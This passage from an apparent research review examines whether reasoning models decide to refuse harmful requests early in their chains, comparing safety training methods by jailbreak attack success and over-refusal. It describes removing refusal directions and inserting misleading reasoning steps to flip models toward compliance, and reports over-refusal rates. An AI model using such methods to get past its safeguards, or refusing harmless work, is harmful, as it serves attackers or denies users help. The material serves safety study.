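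The existing evidence is mixed. Close paraphrases of an opening sentence had no clear effect on R1-8B, the model from which one of the AltTrain models was made. This suggests that a reworded stock sentence would also work. But R1-8B wasn't trained on a fixed safety sentence, and the coded models of Liu and colleagues show that fine-tuning can create a dependence on wording.

Replacing only the stock sentence would leave the verdict in place, so a more demanding test would also change the opening of the assessment from "I think this instruction is" to "My view is that this request is" and let the model supply its own verdict. A researcher could then compare the verdicts and answers with those from the original wording. If the model still judged harmful requests correctly but went on to help, the link between verdict and refusal would depend on the wording. If the verdicts became less accurate,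 the wording would be affecting the assessment itself.

Comparable evidence on frontier models is also lacking. Napa and colleagues could not include proprietary models because companies' interfaces don't let outsiders write part of a model's reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only open models. The companies could run such tests themselves. For everyone else, GPT-OSS-20B is a reasonable substitute, since OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies and anyone can edit its chains. In a published transcript, its reasoning about a drug request contains the phrases "disallowed content" and "Must refuse". If those phrases recur across its refusals, researchers could paraphrase them at run time in the same way.

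## When the refusal is settled inside the model

Rewording a safety sentence can't change the outcome if the model would refuse with any sentence in that place. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for signs of this in models' activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. They found that activations at the very start of the reasoning chain predict fairly well whether a model will refuse. If the same holds for models trained with AltTrain, rewording a stock sentence should make little difference, however the models reason.

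### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. Most of the harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak and the rest from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written requests about threats to public safety and national security. The harmless prompts came mainly from collections designed to provoke needless refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it as one.

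The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations. They took the last layer's activations at the first token of the chain, compressed them to 100 numbers, and fitted

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the compressed activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. They always tested the probe on prompts that it had not seen in training.

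The probe's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the ranking score In and colleagues used for their labelling test, ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every refused prompt above every answered one gives 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on refusals and on compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%. A second probe, given only the first word of the chain instead of the activations, did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on all the prompts together.

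The second probe shows that the signal isn't in the word itself. But that explanation was easy to rule out, because models tend to begin their chains with the same few words. A classifier that reads the whole request would be a harder control, since some kinds of request are refused more often. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the prompts from one harmless collection, 42.9% from another and 3.0% from a third. A probe that identified only which of these three collections a prompt came from would have an AUROC of about 0.67.

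Being able to predict an outcome also does not show that it has already been decided. A teacher may predict from a student's earlier marks that the student will fail an exam they have not yet sat. A model could likewise weigh each request in its reasoning chain and still reach the same predictable verdict every time.

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions in the prompt. The signal was weak until near the end, where it rose sharply. Along the chain, the activations of refused and answered prompts were far apart at the first token, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end. The measure divides the distance between the two groups by the variation within them, so the dip in the middle could reflect greater variation, as different chains discuss different things, rather than the model losing the information.

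### How soon the answers agree

To find out how much of the chain a model needs before its answers agree, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains for each prompt. They cut each chain after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = the average of 4q(1 − q) over the chains.

The value is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals and one compliant answer, q is 0.875 and the value is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. If each answer were a fair coin toss, the value would average 0.875, because eight tosses usually don't split evenly.

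On all four models, the average was already below 0.2 when the chain was cut after 20%, and it fell further with later cuts. An average of 0.2 would result if 46% of the cut chains had one dissenting answer and the others had none. Ri and colleagues conclude that outcomes rarely change after the first fifth of the thinking, and that what follows mostly completes what the opening began.

The variance alone doesn't establish this, because it compares only answers from the same cut. If all eight answers complied after 20% of a chain and all eight refused after 100%, the variance would be 0 at both cuts even though the outcome had reversed.

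A more direct test is to switch thinking off. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, then compared the majority outcomes. These matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking therefore left most outcomes unchanged, although 30% is a substantial share to change. The changes were not clearly improvements. Three of the models tended to comply more with thinking, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

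### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning chains often read as if the model were weighing a request, leaning one way and then the other. Ri and colleagues tested whether these switches affect the answer. They sampled four chains for each of 500 prompts and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one switch between refusal and compliance.

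For each switch, Ri and colleagues cut the chain just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each cut. If 30 answers were refusals before a sentence about possible victims and 80 were refusals after it, the switch would have moved the refusal rate by 50 points in the expected direction. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect, and they call these "performative". About three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

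With 100 answers on each side, a change near an even split has to be about 14 percentage points to be significant, so some of the performative switches may have had effects too small to detect. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. But neither problem is likely to account for a share this large. Among the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the models' answers do sometimes depend on the written reasoning.

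*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models. Their reasoning stayed safe throughout on most prompts, and when it explored something unsafe, it seldom recovered.

### Safety methods on harder prompts

Ri and colleagues also tested existing safety methods, including *R1-ACT*, the earlier version of AltTrain, on the same four models. For R1-ACT, they followed the published training settings and used all 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 of the harmless ones. The table gives results as percentages for three of the models. It shows SafePath in its untrained form, where the software only adds the phrase to the start of the chain.

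| Method | Attack success, Qwen3-8B | Over-refusal, Qwen3-8B | Attack success, Phi-4 | Over-refusal, Phi-4 | Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | Over-refusal, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 6.0 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| SafePath's phrase, untrained | 68.2 | 13.5 | 31.9 | 71.9 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 35.8 | 45.3 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 | 37.8 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
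| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 18.8 | 52.3 |

R1-ACT lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B by 29.9 points but raised over-refusal by 31.8 points. It raised both measures on the other three models, including Olmo-3-7B-Think. SafePath's phrase lowered attack success on Olmo from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%.

No method made any model refuse both more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly make models refuse more, or less, of everything, and the R1-ACT results fit that conclusion. Before R1-ACT training, Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of harmful prompts and 6.0% of harmless ones, a gap of 7.1 points. Afterward, it refused 43.0% and 37.8%, a gap of 5.2 points. GPT-OSS-20B went from refusing 73.5% of harmful prompts and 44.9% of harmless ones to 45.4% and 46.7%, which eliminated its gap.

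The conclusion underrates some of the other methods. ThinkSafe widened the gap on Qwen3-8B to 24.5 points and SafePath's phrase widened it to 18.3, so by this rough measure both made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gaps are all narrow partly because the researchers chose harmful prompts that look innocent and harmless prompts that look dangerous.

R1-ACT's poor results don't contradict those of In and colleagues, who trained other models and tested them mostly on easier prompts. GPT-OSS-20B already had extensive safety training, which fine-tuning on another model's chains may have damaged. STAR-1 also made the model much less safe. But R1-ACT's results do limit how far AltTrain's rewording test generalises, because if the three steps fail on a model, it hardly matters whether they fail equally with either sentence.

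The source of the training text also affected the early signal. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which builds on STAR-1, train on chains from other models. They lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, so the outcome was harder to predict at the start. They also reduced the number of switches in the chain, but not the number that affected the answer. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on text it wrote itself, left the early signal intact and reduced both numbers.

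AltTrain trains on outside text, so it may weaken the early signal too and make the decision to refuse depend more on the chain. Ri and colleagues left R1-ACT out of this analysis because it had failed as a defence, so there is no direct measurement of the method that matters most here.

### Why the chain can still matter

These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found that fixing the chain removes much of the variation in a model's answers. A probe can be accurate on average even if the chain determines the outcome in borderline cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests have the same outcome whatever the chain contains, and that the chain determines the outcome of the other 100. A probe that is right about the 900 and is right half the time on the rest will be 95% accurate.

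Both groups tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, and their results fit this explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's answers to a given prompt varied very little on average, which leaves few prompts where the chain could determine the outcome. Their sentence-by-sentence experiment used only prompts whose outcome differed from chain to chain. Ri and colleagues found low variance across continuations, which would also be expected if the opening of the chain determines the outcome in borderline cases, since even their earliest cut includes that opening.

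The reasoning chain can matter even for requests that a model reliably refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested 100 such requests on the distilled R1-8B, one of the models on which In and colleagues tested AltTrain. They shifted the model's activations away from refusal and varied the chain. The model complied with about 40% of the requests with the original chain in place and 70% with no chain, so the original chain had been helping to sustain the refusal. When the model wrote a new chain under the intervention, it complied with nearly all of the requests. The unaltered model complied with about half when given that new chain.

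Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the activations and partly on the text. Yang, Meier and colleagues did not determine which words in the chain affected refusal. They noticed that the original chains focused on ethical reasons and the altered ones left them out, but they did not check this across the whole sample. Replacing a chain that favours refusal with one that favours compliance is a much larger change than a paraphrase, so the result shows that the text matters but not that its exact wording does.

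### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the model acts on it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), probes could recognise harmful intent partway through the network. Changing a single later step in the computation could still reverse the outcome, even though the earlier probe continued to identify the request as harmful.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found the same gap in a medical model by translating the model's internal states into words. Safety concerns appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it later refused, and for none of the 20 harmless controls. The same concerns appeared for six unsafe requests that it answered, but no refusal formed. The sample is very small, but the result fits In and colleagues' diagnosis that models can recognise harm without acting on it.

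Probes may also pick up information that the text of the chain doesn't reveal. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared probes on the chain's activations with monitors that read its text. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of answers predicted to be safe that are safe with the share of safe answers that are correctly identified. For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT requests, the probe scored 69.1 and the best text monitor scored 52.1. A probe could also predict an answer's safety from the first 20 sentences of a chain, even when the model went on to write up to 50 more.

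The probe's advantage is less clear on R1-7B and R1-8B, the two models that In and colleagues used for the rewording test. The probe had the higher F1 on both, but a text monitor did slightly better on R1-7B (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly better on R1-8B (61.1 against 54.2) by a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a cut-off. For these models, the words of the chain seem to carry about as much information about the outcome as the activations do.

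To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Much of this work relies on a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Removing this direction reliably disables refusal in chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing it from four reasoning models also increased harmful compliance, but less reliably, and typically lowered reasoning scores by 5% to 30%. Refusal in reasoning models is apparently more entangled with their other abilities, or spread across more than one direction.

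Yang and colleagues, who compared the eight safety phrases, used refusal directions to study the start of the chain in distilled R1 models, with chat models from the same families for comparison. While the models read a harmful request, the reasoning models' activations pointed towards refusal to some extent, as the chat models' did. At the first generated token, the refusal signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models but not in the chat models. The drop was much larger in R1-8B than in R1-7B.

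Restoring the signal at that point lowered harmfulness on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 15.0% for R1-7B and from 37.4% to 7.4% for R1-8B, about as much as writing "Safety" there did. The researchers also trained an artificial token, a list of numbers that corresponds to no word. It lowered harmfulness to 4.8% and 2.2%, but raised over-refusal from 13.2% to 37.2% for R1-7B and from 5.2% to 11.6% for R1-8B.

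A safety phrase can therefore work by changing the model's internal state at the start of the chain, and an artificial token can have the same effect. This is strong evidence that no one exact wording is needed, but weaker evidence against a role for meaning, because the artificial token began training as a copy of the token for "Safety". Position mattered a great deal, because a similar token trained for the beginning of the prompt didn't make the models safer.

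Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, trained reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before the chain begins. They had noticed that distilled R1 models were much safer with the chain switched off. They recorded which requests a safe model refused, trained a small classifier to predict those decisions, and trained the reasoning model so that its activations before the chain would predict them too. They also trained it to refuse harmful requests outright. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on R1-7B and from 52.9% to 7.1% on R1-8B. Training on direct refusals alone may account for much of the drop, but the result shows that these models can become very safe without writing an assessment first.

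### What training on reasoning changes

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared the internal mechanisms of refusal in models trained on reasoning and models trained on plain refusals. If training on reasoning only taught a model to produce a phrase, one might expect the mechanisms to be much the same. They trained one version each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with reasoning chains before the responses, and another on the same 20,000 prompts without them. A third version of each model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

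Training with reasoning chains produced a different refusal direction from the other two methods. On all three models, the directions from those two methods resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning. On Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning also made the refusal signal build up gradually through the layers, while the other methods made it peak in the middle layers.

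Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the refusal circuit, the set of components that produce refusal. They ran a model on a harmful request, replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless request, and measured how far the balance shifted between refusing and complying. After training with reasoning, the largest effects came from the blocks that process each token separately rather than from the attention heads, which move information between tokens. On Qwen, however, this was true under all three methods. The most influential of these blocks promoted refusal on Llama but suppressed it on Gemma and Qwen. The evidence that reasoning changes the circuit is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how it does so.

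The behaviour of the models changed unevenly as well (figures in percent):

| Model | StrongREJECT attack success, plain | With reasoning | WildJailbreak attack success, plain | With reasoning | Over-refusal, plain | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 6.7 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 59.6 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 62.4 | 24.0 |

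Reasoning helped on StrongREJECT, which here included simple jailbreaks, but made little difference on WildJailbreak. The drop in over-refusal may look larger than it was because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss refusals from a model that had learned to decline in different words.

The internal differences suggest that training on reasoning chains does more than add a phrase to the output. But they don't show that the new mechanism follows the steps of the reasoning, because the chains also differ from plain refusals in length, vocabulary and position. Comparing AltTrain's original and reworded models in the same way would be more informative. If their refusal directions and circuits nearly matched, training on either sentence would probably have produced the same mechanism.

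### Following the signal through an edited chain

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, developed a way to observe how the internal signal responds when someone edits the chain. Their method, Concept Walk, starts from a safety direction v, the difference between a model's average activations on unsafe and safe prompts. For each step s of the chain, they average the activations into h_s and compute

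α_s = cos(h_s, v),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Plotting α_s step by step shows whether the model's internal state is moving towards "unsafe" or away from it.

The test used Qwen3-4B and requests for music playlists, such as one celebrating fascist history. Halfway through the chain, the researchers inserted a fluent but mistaken step, such as the claim that music is subjective and the playlist is therefore acceptable. The model then wrote the rest. The researchers called a case "hard" if the edit changed the model's answer and "easy" if it didn't.

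The safety signal shifted briefly in easy cases and then returned to its earlier course, but in hard cases the shift lasted for many steps. Li, Damianou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model relies on its reasoning in hard cases and discards it in easy ones.

The result follows partly from the study's design, because the researchers defined hard cases as those in which the answer changed, and a model on its way to a different answer will usually write different text and have different activations. The main results also concern harmless requests, because few unsafe ones remained after filtering. The researchers took the safety direction from the model with thinking switched off, so it may fit the reasoning steps poorly.

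The method would still be suitable for testing a safety template at run time. If rewording a stock sentence barely changed the signal, the wording would matter little for that request. If the signal changed and then recovered, the rewording would have affected the model's processing, but the result would not have depended on it. These cases can't be distinguished by measuring refusal rates alone.

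### If the refusal comes before the template

In an average harmful training example, AltTrain's stock sentence begins after about 53 of the roughly 65 tokens, or some 80% of the way through the chain. In the models that Ri and colleagues tested, the answers mostly agreed after 20% of the chain. If AltTrain models behave similarly, the refusal is usually settled before the stock sentence begins, and rewording that sentence should have almost no effect on safety. This account predicts the result that In and colleagues found, so their result is little evidence that the models follow a structure of reasoning.

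Besides the four things a model might have learned from a stock sentence, training may have strengthened a link between the model's reading of the request and its refusal, so that the written chain mostly accompanies a decision the model has already reached. Such a model would pass every retraining test and would still refuse if its chain were paraphrased at run time. It would also refuse if someone reversed the meaning of both the verdict and the stock sentence, which none of the other four hypotheses predicts. Peng and colleagues' RECAP models came close to this, since they nearly always refused even when flawed reasoning replaced their whole chain.

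An early decision probably does not fully explain AltTrain's results. Removing the harmfulness assessment from the training data made both models less safe, so writing the verdict seems to help. Evidence from R1-8B also suggests that the text of a chain helps sustain a refusal. And since AltTrain's examples come from outside the model, they may have weakened the early signal, as STAR-1's did.

Ri and colleagues' method could show how much the stock sentence contributes. A researcher would cut each of an AltTrain model's reasoning chains for harmful requests just before and just after the stock sentence, close the reasoning, and sample 100 answers from each cut. If at least 95% of the answers from the earlier cut were refusals, no paraphrase could add much. If the refusal rate rose substantially after the sentence, its wording would be worth testing on the requests where the rate rose most.
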